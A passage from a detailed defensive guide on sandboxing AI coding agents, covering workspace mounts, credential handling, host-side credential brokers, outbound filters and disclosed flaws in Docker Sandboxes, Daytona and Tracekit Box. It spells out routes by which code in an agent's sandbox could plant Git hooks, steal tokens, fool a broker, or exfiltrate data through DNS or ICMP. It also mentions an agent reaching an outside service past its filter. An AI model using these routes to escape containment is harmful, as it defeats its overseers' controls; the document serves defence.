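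The file server should enforce read-only access, because the sandbox cannot change the server's rules. Code with administrator rights inside the virtual machine can change a restriction that exists only there. A second restriction inside the sandbox does no harm and can produce clearer error messages.

Docker Engine also had a flaw in its read-only bind mounts, CVE-2026-135124. According to Docker, while a user was copying files into a running container, a process there could remove the mount's write protection. The copied files could then modify the host directory behind the mount. Docker fixed the flaw in Engine version 29.10.1 on 24 November 2026. The flaw matters more for platforms that wrap ordinary Docker, because they use the host's Engine.

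### Files that host tools run later

Even if every path check works, write access to the workspace covers source code and also files that other tools later run, such as the Git hooks and build files mentioned earlier.

| File | What runs it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Git hooks | Git on the host | At a commit, push or other Git action |
| Git settings in `.git/config` | Git on the host | During ordinary Git commands, if a setting names an external program |
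| Build files and package scripts | Build tools and package managers on the host | During a build or installation |
| Editor tasks | The developer's editor | When the developer starts a task or, in some cases, opens the project |
| Agent settings in `.claude` or `.codex` | A coding agent that the developer runs on the host | Automatically, for hooks and startup commands |
| CI configuration | The project's build server | After a push |

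The agent settings are easy to overlook. If a developer uses Claude Code in a sandbox and later runs it directly on a laptop in the same project, hooks that the sandboxed agent added to the project settings could run on the laptop. Changes to the CI configuration affect the build server, where the consequences may be worse than on the laptop because build servers often hold deployment keys.

Docker advises developers to treat changed workspace files like a pull request from an untrusted contributor. They need to review the files before doing anything that would run them. If a developer reviews only the source code and then commits it, a new Git hook can run during the commit. `git diff` doesn't show hooks, the repository's Git settings or untracked files. `git status` lists most new files but not ignored ones, which in many projects include editor settings.

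CVE-2026-121614 shows how the platform itself can run something the agent has written. Git's configuration can name external programs for Git to start, for instance to detect changed files more quickly. Docker Sandboxes ran some Git commands on the host without neutralising these settings, as stack.watch describes. In Dana's case, an attack would have gone through four stages:

1. Dana runs a sandbox with the repository mounted directly and writable.
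2. Hostile code in that sandbox changes the repository's Git settings. Nothing visible happens.
3. Later, Dana starts another sandbox in clone mode and fetches its commits.
4. Docker's host-side Git command reads the changed settings and starts the attacker's program with Dana's permissions.

The flaw affected versions from 0.31.0 until the fix in 0.50.0 and has a severity score of 7.1. Publishing a kit could also trigger it from version 0.39.0 onward. A clone-mode sandbox could not make the change itself because its mount of the host repository was read-only.

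Users who followed Docker's September advice and switched to clone mode could still have been exposed if hostile code in an earlier direct-mode sandbox had altered the repository's settings. Deleting that sandbox would not have helped, because the changed file was on the host. The advice was still sound for the two flaws it addressed.

The fix covers Git commands that Docker Sandboxes runs. Dana's own Git commands still use the repository's settings, as do those that many editors run in the background to mark changed files. After a direct-mode session with an agent that might have been misled, Dana should check `.git/config` and the hooks in a plain text viewer before opening the project in an editor. Making a fresh clone on the host and transferring only the reviewed changes would be more reliable.

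Docker found a related problem in the command for signing kits. Before version 0.51.0, the command ran filter programs named in Git's configuration while checking the contents of signed files. It now skips those programs.

Besides files, a sandbox can pass text to the host through the clipboard. Docker's security documentation warns developers who have run untrusted code to check the clipboard before pasting. Since version 0.51.0, users have had to opt in to copying text from a local sandbox to the host clipboard.

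### Direct mount, private clone or no mount

Docker Sandboxes lets the developer choose between three ways of giving the agent a project.

| | Direct mount | Clone mode | No mount |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the agent can change on the host** | Every file in the workspace, and outside files with a hard link there | Nothing through the repository mount | No project files |
| **What the agent can read** | The same files | Everything under the repository's top directory, including untracked files | Only what the developer brings in |
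| **How work returns** | Immediately | The developer fetches commits, then merges or checks them out | Through a Git server or the copy command |
| **Main cost to the developer** | Careful review before using host tools | Extra steps, and disk space for a second copy | Setting up the project and retrieving the results |

A **direct mount** is the most convenient option. Dana can watch the agent's edits appear in the editor, correct them and run the shop without transferring anything. It suits short tasks under close supervision, but Dana and the agent share the same Git data, so they can interfere with each other if both run Git commands at once. Before version 0.38.0 of the platform, creating a sandbox could also corrupt the host repository's Git configuration for developers who used certain conditional settings.

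In **clone mode**, the agent works in a private copy made from a read-only mount of the repository. Commits don't include Git hooks or Git settings, so an attacker in the sandbox can't use them to place either in Dana's repository. Commits can still include build files, package scripts and tracked editor settings, which can run on the host once Dana merges or checks out the agent's branch. Dana still needs to review these changes, but Git shows them.

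The read-only mount hides nothing in the repository. If Dana's `.env` file contains the password for the shop's database, the agent can read it even though Git ignores the file and never copies it into the clone. The agent may read the file without hostile intent, for example when a test fails because the database address is missing. Because the mount starts at the repository's top directory, a developer who wants help with one component of a large company repository gives the agent read access to all of it.

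Docker's documentation is less clear about `.git/config`. It states that credentials and settings in this file "stay on the host" because the clone has its own configuration, but it also states that all files under the repository's top directory are readable in the sandbox. The first statement probably means only that the clone does not inherit the settings. A developer whose configuration contains an access token, perhaps in a remote URL, should assume that the agent can read the token.

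Clone mode also requires a Git repository. The clone contains only committed work, so Dana would have to commit a half-finished change before the agent could build on it in the usual way. The sandbox must be running when Dana fetches the results, and deleting it destroys any commits that Dana has not fetched. Fetching does not transfer files that Git ignores, such as a finished build, so Dana has to retrieve them another way, usually with the copy command.

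**Mounting no directory** gives the agent the least access to host files. Dana supplies the code through Git or a copy, leaves out `.env`, and retrieves the results when the agent finishes. This takes more preparation, and a private repository requires logging in from inside the sandbox. The agent's files survive a restart but disappear when Dana deletes the sandbox. This option suits unfamiliar code that is unrelated to an existing project.

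For the checkout repair, clone mode is probably the best compromise if Dana first moves `.env` outside the repository or replaces its contents with test credentials. Docker recommends clone mode for unfamiliar agents and for several agents working on the same repository. It protects the host's copy from every agent and keeps the agents' unfinished changes separate.

The choice of workspace does not affect other shared directories. Docker's store of agent skills, introduced in version 0.37.0, is writable by default in new sandboxes and can be mounted even when the project is not. A misled agent in one sandbox could alter a skill that an agent in another sandbox later follows. Developers who don't need shared skills can turn the mount off when they create a sandbox.

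## Credentials placed inside the sandbox

Dana's launch request names two credentials, `github` and `model-provider`, and `DATABASE_URL` probably contains a third. A credential broker outside the sandbox could keep them on the host and add them to approved requests. Many tools instead put credentials inside the sandbox, where command-line programs look for them. Hostile code can then steal them without escaping the sandbox.

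### Five ways in

| Way in | Who can read or use it | How long it stays | Do other sandboxes share it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mounted login directory, such as `~/.codex` | Any process running as the agent's account or as root can read it | On the host, even after the sandbox's deletion | Yes, if they mount the same directory |
| Shared volume | The same processes can read it | Until someone deletes the volume | Yes, if they attach the volume |
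| Copied file | The same processes can read it | Until the sandbox's deletion | No, but other copies may hold the same login |
| Environment variable | Usually every process in the sandbox can read it | For the life of the sandbox | Only if the user or preset gives them the same value |
| Forwarded SSH agent | Any process that can open the agent's socket can use the keys, but none can read them | While forwarding is active | Yes, if the platform forwards the same agent to them |

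On Linux, Claude Code saves its login in a file that only the owner's account can read, according to Anthropic's *Authentication*. This helps protect the login from other users on a shared computer, but in a sandbox the project's tests, build tools and package install scripts normally run under the same account as the agent, so any of them can read the file.

obra's *packnplay*, a launcher that runs Claude Code, Codex and similar agents in Docker containers, lets the user choose which credentials to mount. In its README, as it stood in November 2025, the options cover Git, SSH, the GitHub command-line tool, GPG (a signing and encryption program), npm and AWS. The tool saves the choice as a default, so a developer who turns on AWS access for one task also gives it to later sandboxes until the setting changes. The README lists `~/.claude` as a read-write mount and mentions no option to leave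 it out. On a Mac, where Claude Code normally keeps its login in the encrypted Keychain, packnplay extracts the login and copies it into the container.

*Codex CLI in Docker*, a guide published on 30 March 2026, has a similar recipe that mounts the whole `~/.codex` directory so that the user has to log in only once. A second recipe mounts only the configuration file, read-only, and supplies an API key as a variable. Code in the container can still steal the key, but it does not get the developer's ChatGPT login.

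Mounting a directory often shares more than the task needs. `~/.ssh` may hold keys for several servers, and `~/.aws` may hold profiles for several accounts. Anthropic's *Development containers* advises against mounting either from the host, and recommends tokens that are short-lived or limited to one repository. For cloud providers, it recommends environment variables over mounted files. The variables are no harder to read than files, but the developer at least has to select a particular credential.

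Attackers already target these files. The Next Web's *A popular OpenAI Codex tool with 29,000 weekly downloads has been quietly* describes codexui-android, a working npm package that sent the contents of Codex's login file to an attacker's server. The malicious code was only in the published package, so a developer who reviewed the GitHub repository would have missed it. OSV's *Malicious code in auth-javascript (npm)* lists three packages that collected environment variables and home-directory contents. A container does not protect a login file from such packages if the developer has mounted the file inside it.

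### Volumes, copies and variables

The first version of Docker Sandboxes ran agents in containers and kept the user's Claude credentials in a shared volume. It required Docker Desktop 4.50, released in November 2025, or later. According to Docker's *Configure Claude Code*, the user entered an Anthropic API key on the first run, and all later Claude sandboxes used the stored key automatically. The key remained even after the user deleted a sandbox. Hostile code in one project could therefore steal the key that the user relied on for every project. An alternative mode stored nothing centrally and required a manual login in each container.

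Docker replaced this design in Docker Desktop 4.58.0, released on 26 January 2026 (Docker, 2026). Sandboxes became microVMs, and Claude's credentials came from an environment variable or an interactive login, according to Docker's *Migrating from legacy sandboxes*. The current standalone product normally uses its host-side proxy instead. Upgrading to 4.58.0 left the old volume in place, so anyone who used the first version may still need to delete it.

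Anthropic recommends mounting a named volume at `~/.claude` so that developers don't have to log in again after rebuilding a development container, which discards its home directory. The `~/.claude` directory also contains user settings and session history. If several projects share the volume, an agent misled in one project could read conversations about another or change the settings used in that other project's container. Anthropic's reference configuration avoids this by giving each container its own volume.

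A volume can also hold less than the host directory it replaces. Another container launcher, sandcage, copies only the SSH keys that the user's Git remotes need, according to its *SSH Key Access* (2026). The agent can still read those keys, but the user's other keys stay on the host.

Copying a login file into the sandbox keeps the sandbox from changing the original. OpenAI's *Authentication* explains how to copy Codex's `auth.json` into a Docker container if the usual browser login does not work there, although it recommends logging in with a one-time code instead. It also says to treat the file "like a password", because the file contains access tokens in plain text. Deleting the sandbox removes the copy but does not cancel the login, so anyone who has already read the file can keep using the tokens.

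A platform may write credentials to a file in the sandbox without the developer noticing. In summer 2026, the personal blog Arrange Act Assert reported that Docker Sandboxes wrote image registry logins to a file the agent could read, although it kept model keys on the host. Docker now says its proxy handles registry logins without writing them to the sandbox's file system.

Docker's *Advanced configurations*, which covers the early container version, advises developers to put only test keys in environment variables. That version set the variables when it created a sandbox and couldn't change them later, so a developer who replaced a stolen key also had to recreate the sandbox.

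packnplay can run a company's credential tool on the host and pass the resulting AWS credentials to the container as variables. It doesn't refresh them, so they may expire during a long session. This is inconvenient for the developer, but it also limits how long a thief can use them.

According to *Codex CLI in Docker*, OpenAI's hosted Codex service keeps variables available throughout the task but removes secrets after the setup script, before the agent starts. This works for a token that downloads private packages, but not for a database password that the agent's tests need. Package install scripts run during setup, while the secrets are still present.

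### Read-only mounts and token refresh

packnplay's README says that it mounts most credential files "read-only for security", and Docker's early documentation included an example that mounted `~/.aws` read-only. A read-only mount prevents the sandbox from deleting a key or changing a configuration file. It does not protect the secret itself, because a thief only needs to read it.

Tools that refresh their logins often need write access to the file that stores their credentials. After a browser login, a service typically issues a short-lived access token, which authenticates requests, and a longer-lived refresh token, which the tool exchanges for new access tokens. According to OpenAI's *Maintain Codex account auth in CI/CD (advanced)*, if the last refresh was more than about eight days ago, Codex requests new tokens before it continues and writes them to `auth.json`. It can also refresh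 them after the server rejects a request.

With a read-only mount, Codex could not save the new tokens, so the next session would load the old ones, and the old refresh token might no longer work. Separate copies can cause the same problem. OpenAI warns that a login may fail because another machine or job has already replaced its refresh token, and tells users not to share one file between concurrent jobs. Two sandboxes that mount the same `~/.codex` directory at once would break this rule even if neither contained hostile code.

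Giving the sandbox its own login avoids this conflict. The sandbox can refresh that login without changing the host's file, and the developer may be able to revoke it without logging out elsewhere.

### Writable settings

Login directories usually contain settings too, and some settings specify programs to run. Claude Code's `apiKeyHelper`, for example, runs a shell script that returns an API key. Settings in a project's directory affect that project, as with the hooks described earlier, but settings in the host's `~/.claude` apply to every project the developer opens. Write access to that directory could therefore let hostile code in one sandbox run a program on the host later, during unrelated work.

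packnplay's AWS support has a related weakness. The tool mounts `~/.aws` read-write so that AWS tools can refresh login tokens and save temporary data. If the selected profile obtains credentials through an external command, packnplay also reads that command from the AWS configuration file and runs it on the host. If the configuration file is in the writable directory, code in one session could influence what the host runs when the next session starts. A safer design would mount the configuration file read-only and give the sandbox write access only to the token and cache directories.

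NVD's *CVE-2026-25725 Detail* describes a flaw in Claude Code's own sandbox in versions before 2.1.2. Hostile code could plant settings that later ran with the host's privileges.

A separate configuration directory for the sandbox would keep these changes away from the host's tools. Claude Code lets the developer select the directory with an environment variable, and each directory has its own settings, session history and login. This works only if the developer never uses the sandbox's directory on the host.

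### Forwarded SSH agents

Docker Sandboxes began forwarding the developer's SSH agent in version 0.28.0, released in April 2026, and now does so by default. The private keys stay on the host, but Docker notes that any process in the sandbox can use the SSH agent to log in to a server or sign data.

If Dana's key gives access to every repository in her GitHub account, hostile code in the sandbox could use it to read or change all of them, as long as the sandbox's network rules allow the connection. GitHub's *Using SSH agent forwarding* warns that people on a remote server can use forwarded keys "as you" while the connection lasts. The effects can outlast the connection. If code in the sandbox signed a malicious commit with Dana's key, for example, the signature would still be valid after the sandbox stopped.

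Restricting the forwarded socket to one account does not help much. *Safer SSH agent forwarding* quotes the OpenSSH manual's warning that anyone able to bypass file permissions on the remote machine can use the forwarded SSH agent. A coding agent in Docker Sandboxes can bypass them because its account can become an administrator.

The SSH agent in the password manager 1Password shows an authorisation prompt when remote code tries to use a key. This suits occasional use, but a coding agent working unattended would have to wait for approval. OpenSSH's *SSH agent restriction* describes experimental controls, planned for version 8.9, that limit where a key can authenticate. They can prevent a GitHub key from being used on other servers, but they cannot limit it to one GitHub repository because all of Dana's repositories use the same server.

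*Sandboxing coding agents* (Lee, August 2026) describes a way to limit what a sandbox's keys can do. A second SSH agent holds only one key, used for signing commits. GitHub accepts this key for signatures but not for logins, so it cannot be used to access any repository. The sandbox uses a separate token with an expiry date and access to one repository. Hostile code could still sign commits, but the dedicated key shows that they came from a coding agent.

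Lee also stores the GitHub token for a single sandbox. By contrast, Docker's *Authenticate command-line tools* suggests using the token from the developer's existing GitHub command-line login. That token often gives access to many repositories, and stored secrets are global by default.

### Daytona's credential exposure

A platform can also put its own credential inside a sandbox by mistake. On 9 April 2026, a security researcher reported that code in a Daytona sandbox could obtain the API credential of the account that had launched it. According to Daytona's *Security Advisory* (2026), when a customer authenticated to a sandbox with the command-line tool or SDK, Daytona passed the customer's credential to a process in the sandbox that kept it in memory.

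For convenience, Daytona's default snapshot let users become root without a password. Anyone with a shell in such a sandbox could therefore read the credential from the other process's memory. Custom snapshots that allowed passwordless root access were also vulnerable, but those without sudo or root access were not.

The stolen credential had all the permissions of the account that launched the sandbox. It could typically be used to access the organisation's other sandboxes, read and write files, and make any API call available to the customer. Hostile code in one sandbox could therefore have reached all the others through the control API, without breaking the isolation between them.

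Daytona received the report at 16:00 UTC and had confirmed the problem by 18:15. It deployed the fix in Europe at 20:36 and in the United States at 20:44. Its proxy now removes the authorization header before forwarding a request, so the credential no longer reaches the sandbox. Daytona found that the problem was broader than reported and said that the patch covered all of it, but gave no details.

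The sandbox did not need the customer's credential, because the proxy could check the caller before forwarding the request. Removing root access from the default snapshot would have blocked the reported method, but the credential would have stayed in memory, where another flaw might have exposed it.

The fix could not invalidate credentials already stolen. Daytona found no evidence of theft, but acknowledged that a thief's requests would have looked like ordinary API traffic in its logs. It told affected customers to replace their keys, including those used by service accounts and build systems, and to check their audit logs for unexplained actions.

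### Scope, lifetime and revocation

The cost of a stolen credential depends partly on its scope, meaning what it allows the thief to do. It also depends on how long the thief can use it. Use ends when the credential expires or when someone revokes it, whichever comes first. A simple estimate is:

loss = scope × the shorter of remaining lifetime and time to revocation

All numbers in this example are invented. Dana's GitHub account has 40 repositories of equal value, and a thief steals a new token. Time to revocation runs from the theft, so it includes the time Dana takes to notice. The loss, in repository-hours, is the number of repositories exposed multiplied by the hours of access.

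| Credential | Scope | Lifetime | Time to revocation | Loss | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account-wide token | 40 repositories | 90 days | 72 hours | 40 × 72 = 2,880 | – |
| One-repository token | 1 repository | 90 days | 72 hours | 1 × 72 = 72 | 97.5% |
| Short-lived token | 40 repositories | 8 hours | 72 hours | 40 × 8 = 320 | 89% |
| Quickly revoked token | 40 repositories | 90 days | 12 hours | 40 × 12 = 480 | 83% |

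A token limited to one repository and eight hours would cut the loss by 99.7 percent, to 8 repository-hours. Revoking it after 12 hours instead of 72 would make no difference, because it would already have expired. Cutting the account-wide token's lifetime from 90 days to 45 would also make no difference if Dana still revoked it after three days.

The estimate assumes that harm grows steadily with time, but a thief may need only a few minutes to copy all 40 repositories. In that case, a narrower scope is the only change in the table that prevents much of the loss. A short token lifetime also gives little protection while hostile code is running in the sandbox, because the code can read each new token as it arrives.

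Real credentials often have a narrow scope or a short lifetime, but not both. For example, Claude Code can generate a token that lasts a year but only works for model requests. A thief could use it to consume part of the user's subscription allowance, but not to open remote-control sessions or reach the services connected to the user's Claude account.

The lifetime of Codex logins is less clear. The Next Web quotes Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido as saying that the stolen refresh tokens do not expire, but OpenAI lists an expired refresh token as a reason a login may stop working. A developer whose `auth.json` has been stolen should revoke the login rather than wait for it to expire.

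Moving a credential outside the sandbox does not narrow its scope. In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) assessed a credential vault made by their employer, Corvic. On a scale that goes up to 25, they scored the risk from excessive permissions at 20 without the vault and 15 with it, while the score for finding a credential inside the sandbox fell from 20 to 4. These scores are the researchers' own judgments, but the difference is plausible because, as with malicious kits, code can misuse a brokered key without stealing it.

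### When putting a credential inside makes sense

To mount a login, the developer adds one setting, and the tool then works as it does on the host, with no proxy to configure or maintain. A broker can fail because of an ordinary configuration error. In one of Kenney and colleagues' two experiments, the vault was set up to send an API key in a header, but the service required it in the URL, so the request failed. The key stayed secret, but a developer who needed the service would have had to fix the configuration or supply the key another way.

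Subscriptions are another reason. Codex uses a ChatGPT login by default, and OpenAI bills API keys separately at standard rates. Some features also require a subscription login, such as the Docker Sandboxes feature that connects Claude Code to the developer's Chrome browser.

Docker's proxy can handle subscription logins for several built-in agents, but not for third-party agents, including those based on a built-in agent. If the user logs in to a third-party agent inside the sandbox, the real token stays there. For automated Codex jobs that need a ChatGPT account, OpenAI's *Access tokens* describes a separate token that the developer can supply instead of copying a login file. This token is tied to the user who created it, so it needs the same protection as any other secret.

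Some tools cannot get their credentials through a web proxy. A database connection usually uses its own protocol, so a proxy that adds headers to web requests cannot supply the password in `DATABASE_URL`. GPG signing normally needs access to the private key or to a program that can use it.

In these cases, the developer can limit the damage by creating a separate credential for the sandbox. Dana could use a GitHub token that expires after a day and covers only the shop's repository. If her model login has to be inside the sandbox, she could create it there and keep it in a volume that no other project uses. `DATABASE_URL` should point to a disposable test database with its own password.

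## Credentials kept outside the sandbox and the outbound filter

Dana's agent uses the `github` and `model-provider` credentials over HTTPS, so a credential broker on the host can supply both without placing either in the sandbox. The same traffic must also pass through the outbound filter, which controls where the sandbox may connect. Docker Sandboxes uses one host-side proxy for both jobs. The broker changes requests, while the filter only permits or refuses them, but both must determine each request's actual destination.

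### One model request through a broker

Suppose the agent asks Anthropic's API for help with the checkout page. The steps below are typical of brokers, with details from Docker's documentation.

1. The agent looks for an API key and finds a placeholder, such as the text `proxy-managed`. No provider accepts this as a key.
2. The agent's HTTP client connects to the proxy on the host and names its destination, `api.anthropic.com`.
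3. The client expects an encrypted connection to Anthropic, which the proxy could not read or change. The proxy therefore ends the encryption itself. It presents a certificate for `api.anthropic.com` from its own certificate authority, which the platform has told the sandbox to trust.
4. The proxy compares the destination with its rules to see whether a credential belongs to that host.
5. It looks up the real key on the host and overwrites the authentication header with it.
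6. It opens a second encrypted connection, this time to Anthropic, checks the server's certificate and forwards the request.
7. It passes the reply back and masks any credential in it. This matters most for browser sign-ins, because the provider's reply contains new tokens. The proxy keeps these and gives the sandbox placeholders.
8. It writes a log entry. Since version 0.37.0, Docker has offered audit records for each allowed connection, including whether it succeeded and how long it took.

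Some clients ignore proxy settings. Docker routes their traffic through a second proxy that applies the same network rules but adds no credentials, so their requests still carry the placeholder credential and the provider should reject them.

Docker normally stores the real key in the operating system's keychain. On a Linux machine without one, such as a server, Docker falls back to a file that any program running under Dana's account can read. A broker protects keys from the sandbox but does little to protect them from other programs on the host.

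### What must hold at each step

| Step | Condition | Flaw that broke it |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | Nothing in the sandbox works as a credential without the broker | SSH sessions that copied keys into sandboxes |
| Connection | Only the intended clients can use the proxy | Other local users could reach a company proxy through Docker's daemon |
| Interception | The broker's certificates are valid only for hosts that need a credential, and its signing key stays on the host | – |
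| Destination match | The broker compares names in one standard form and checks the approved destination on every request | CVE-2026-136998, CVE-2026-105570 |
| Insertion | The request leaves with one credential, which the broker chose | CVE-2026-105452 |
| Forwarding | The broker connects to the host it checked and verifies that host's certificate | Coder's AI Bridge Proxy |
| Reply | No usable form of the credential reaches the sandbox | CVE-2026-105570 |
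| Log | Every use appears with the credential's name and destination, but not its value | CVE-2026-136998 |

The first condition can fail even if the broker works perfectly. Until version 0.37.1 of Docker Sandboxes, released on 29 July 2026, SSH sessions copied variables such as `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY` and `GH_TOKEN` from the developer's machine into the sandbox by default. Version 0.38.0 stopped Claude Desktop's SSH sessions from exposing login tokens in the sandbox. In both cases, the credentials bypassed the broker. A kit can also turn off the masking of sign-in replies, which sends the real tokens into the sandbox.

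Approval of destinations has a similar gap. Docker requires this approval for third-party kits in the version 2 format, but kits in the older version 1 format receive their declared credentials without it.

Docker's experimental custom secrets are for programs that need a key somewhere other than a header, so the proxy replaces the placeholder wherever it appears in a request to a listed host, including the body. If that host publishes what it receives, for example as comments or code snippets, the real key could appear on a public page. Custom secrets are therefore best kept for services that do not publish request contents. Since version 0.51.0, Docker no longer substitutes a custom secret that has no destination hosts.

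OSV's *GHSA-84rm-42xw-mx52* describes a flaw in the AI Bridge Proxy from Coder, a company that makes development environments. By default, the proxy accepted any certificate when it connected to the Coder server to forward requests. An attacker on the network between the two could pose as the server and collect session tokens, users' own provider keys and complete prompts. Installations that ran both programs on one machine were effectively unaffected.

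### Two flaws in Docker's broker

Docker disclosed two more flaws on 8 October 2026. The site stack.watch gives them severity scores of 5.9 and 6.7 but lists no fixed version for either, so users of older releases can't tell from these entries whether they are affected.

CVE-2026-105452 is a flaw in how Docker's proxy handled services that accept credentials in more than one header. The proxy put the real key in one header, but removed a credential from another only if it recognised the value as a placeholder. Code in the sandbox could therefore add a credential that the proxy didn't recognise, and the proxy would forward it with the real key.

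This could make some services treat the request as coming from the attacker's account, though it did not reveal Dana's key. If that account kept a history, the attacker could read whatever the sandbox had sent, perhaps the shop's source code. The outbound filter would have recorded an ordinary connection to a permitted provider.

Overwriting the header supplies a key and also ties the traffic to Dana's account. To do this reliably, the proxy has to remove every authentication header the service accepts, whatever it contains, before inserting its own. With a filter but no broker, code in the sandbox can sign in to a permitted service with any account.

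CVE-2026-105570 concerned browser sign-ins. Host names are case-insensitive, and Docker's proxy ignored case when it routed requests, but not when it decided whether to mask the tokens in a login server's reply. A request that capitalized the server's name differently therefore reached the real server, but its reply was not masked. If the user then completed the sign-in, the sandbox received the access and refresh tokens in readable form.

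The flaw scored higher than the other one, which seems right because a stolen refresh token may let a thief use the account after the sandbox is gone. The attack needed the user to sign in, but a developer who has just started a new sandbox expects to do that.

This kind of mismatch is usually fixed by converting the host name to a standard form once and using the result for every later decision. Paths are harder to standardize because some servers treat them as case-sensitive and others do not. Since version 0.53.0, Docker's rules have ignored case in URL paths and query parameters. This makes blocking rules harder to evade, but a rule meant to permit one path may now also permit another that differs only in case.

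### A test of a credential vault

On 27 September 2026, Kenney and colleagues tested their employer's credential vault from inside the platform's sandbox. Code in the sandbox names a connector, a stored record of one service and its login method, and the vault adds the credential to requests for that service's address. They ran two experiments, one with a connector for FRED, an economic data service, and one with a connector for GitHub. They set the expected result of every probe in advance.

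| What the probes examined | Result |
|---|---|
| The sandbox's 20 environment variables | No credential found |
| 12 common locations for credential files | None of the files existed |
| The request as the code prepared it, before it left the sandbox | No authentication header |
| Three echo services, which return the request they receive | No credential arrived |
| OpenAI's API, with only another service's connector attached | OpenAI refused access |
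| Two cloud metadata addresses, which can issue credentials to a machine | No answer within six seconds |
| GitHub's API, with the GitHub connector attached | The login succeeded |

All 16 probes, in seven groups, gave the expected security result. The successful GitHub login is the positive control, because a vault that never added a credential would have passed the other tests. The echo services and OpenAI's API are negative controls, which check that the credential does not go where it shouldn't.

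The FRED experiment lacked a working positive control, because its request failed on the configuration error described earlier. Kenney and colleagues scored this separately as a functional failure, so it does not lower the count of 16. The echo services received no FRED key, but this is weak evidence because FRED would have returned the same error message if the vault had added no key at all. The GitHub experiment provides stronger evidence, because the login worked while two echo services received nothing.

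The search for credentials relied on known token formats and suggestive variable names, so it could have missed a key in an unusual format. The tests did not cover redirects, DNS rebinding, capture of refreshed tokens or approved destinations controlled by an attacker. None of the reported probes used a second credential or a different spelling of a host name, so a vault with Docker's two October flaws could have passed them all. Kenney and colleagues call the study a functional evaluation, not a certification.

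### Tracekit Box

*Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes an open-source system that combines a broker, an outbound filter and a signed log. Each job runs in its own microVM, which has no network card and can reach the host only through a few channels that a host daemon controls. The daemon requests a decision from a separate program, the signer, for every command started from the host, every connection and every file change returned to the project. The signer then adds a signed entry to the log.

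The broker's rules are stricter than Docker's. Each secret is tied to exact host names, with no wildcards, and to one header. Its placeholder consists of the prefix `tkbox_`, the secret's name and 32 random hexadecimal digits. On connections that the proxy reads, it blocks any request with the placeholder outside its assigned header and records the attempt. It also searches replies for the real value in several common encodings and removes it. Each microVM's certificate authority is valid only for the hosts that have a secret.

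Tracekit Box catches some mistakes before a job starts, so the proxy does not have to catch them all. It refuses any workspace file that contains a secret's value. It also leaves common credential files, such as `.env`, out of the workspace, so Dana's database password would not reach the agent by accident, whereas in Docker's clone mode it could.

In a run on 26 October 2026, all 13 end-to-end checks passed in 28.5 seconds, including the time to download an image and start the microVM. Two tested the broker. In one, a test server received the real token while the sandbox had only the placeholder. In the other, the proxy rejected a request with the placeholder in the wrong header. These two checks each took about a tenth of a second, but Ghosh did not benchmark the proxy, so its effect on a busy agent is unknown.

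The more revealing results came from fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of odd inputs to find one that breaks a stated rule. Fifteen such tests found nine defects, six of them in the proxy, and Ghosh fixed them all. Four of the six broke conditions in the table above:

- A malformed request could name one host inside a connection to another. The proxy would add the real secret, and a server that forwarded requests by the inner name could have passed it on. The log would have shown only the approved host.
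- The proxy did not mask replies with certain invalid status codes.
- The text that replaced a secret could combine with the characters around it to form the secret again.
- If one secret contained another and the reply arrived in pieces, parts of the longer one could survive.

The proxy has about 4,600 lines of code and almost as many lines of tests, and its developer had written down the rules it was supposed to follow, but it still had these defects. A broker added to a platform in an afternoon probably has more.

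The log of a demonstration job contains 102 signed records, including 39 decisions about connections and one use of a secret, which is short enough for a person to check. However, the signer's default rules flagged and allowed all 39 connections, so the flags don't help a reviewer find an unusual one. The signatures show that nobody altered the entries afterwards, but an entry could still be false, because the signer ran under the same account as the daemon and another program under that account could have forged a record.

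Ghosh has not yet tested the system against a capable agent that is trying to escape. The paper lists none of the agent sandboxes it compares as keeping keys outside the sandbox, but it omits Docker Sandboxes, which does this with a broker.

### The same gate seen from the network

When a request goes to the wrong destination, a broker withholds the key, while an outbound filter refuses the connection. Docker sends all outgoing TCP traffic through a proxy on the host machine and allows a connection only if a rule matches its destination. It blocks ICMP, which ping uses, and turns UDP off by default.

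Encryption makes it harder for the outbound filter to tell where a connection is going. The cloud company Vercel offers a sandbox that runs code in microVMs. According to Vercel's *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, its filter reads the server name from the unencrypted start of a connection and also checks the network address. Ordinary permitted connections then pass through without decryption, so the filter cannot read their contents, and programs that accept only a particular certificate still work.

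A filter that checks only the outer host name cannot check the encrypted request inside. Vercel warns that a client can give one host name outside the encryption and another in the request. If both sites use the same infrastructure, the request may reach the one the developer did not permit. Many providers reject such requests, but Vercel's filter does not prevent them by default. Tracekit Box also checks the outer name, but by default it decrypts only connections to hosts that have a secret, so it would also miss mismatches in other encrypted connections. Docker's help text acknowledges that blocking by name has a related limit when a permitted and a forbidden host share a network address.

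Decrypting everything would expose these mismatches, but it would also break programs that accept only a particular certificate, and the proxy would handle the contents of every connection. For Dana, it makes sense to decrypt only the connections that need a credential or a detailed rule, and to keep the list of other destinations short.

The filter also has to control DNS resolution. Tracekit Box looks up each domain name on the host, refuses private addresses and cloud metadata services, and connects to the address it has just checked, which prevents DNS rebinding.

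### Channels that a list of domains leaves open

A list of permitted domains normally applies to web connections. Three flaws from 2026 show other ways for data to leave.

The first used name lookups. Before connecting to a site, a program asks a DNS server for the site's address. The request travels to servers run by the domain's owner, so the name can carry a little information to them. Docker's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026) explains that Docker Sandboxes applied its list to web connections but not to these lookups. The sandbox's DNS server forwarded any name to the host, so hostile code could send data to an attacker's domain without connecting to it. The flaw affected versions from 0.13.0 until the fix in 0.33.0 and has a severity score of 5.7.

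Each lookup carries little data, but an API key is short enough to leak this way. Ghosh cites a September 2026 case in which an OpenAI research agent reached an outside service through a channel that its network filter did not cover.

Docker now applies the network rules to DNS lookups too. Until version 0.39.0, this could make a lookup fail for a host that the rules permitted only on an unusual port. In Tracekit Box, the proxy makes lookups on the host, so the microVM makes none. The proxy looks up an unlisted name only after a person has approved the destination, because the lookup could send the name to an attacker's server.

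The second flaw affected ICMP, which Docker Sandboxes blocked with a rule applied when it created a sandbox's network. After a restart, the Docker daemon rebuilt existing networks from disk without the rule. According to Docker's *CVE-2026-12539* (2026), code in a sandbox that survived the restart could then explore the network and send data to any host, even one outside the list of permitted domains. Version 0.33.0 also fixed this flaw, which has a severity score of 5.1.

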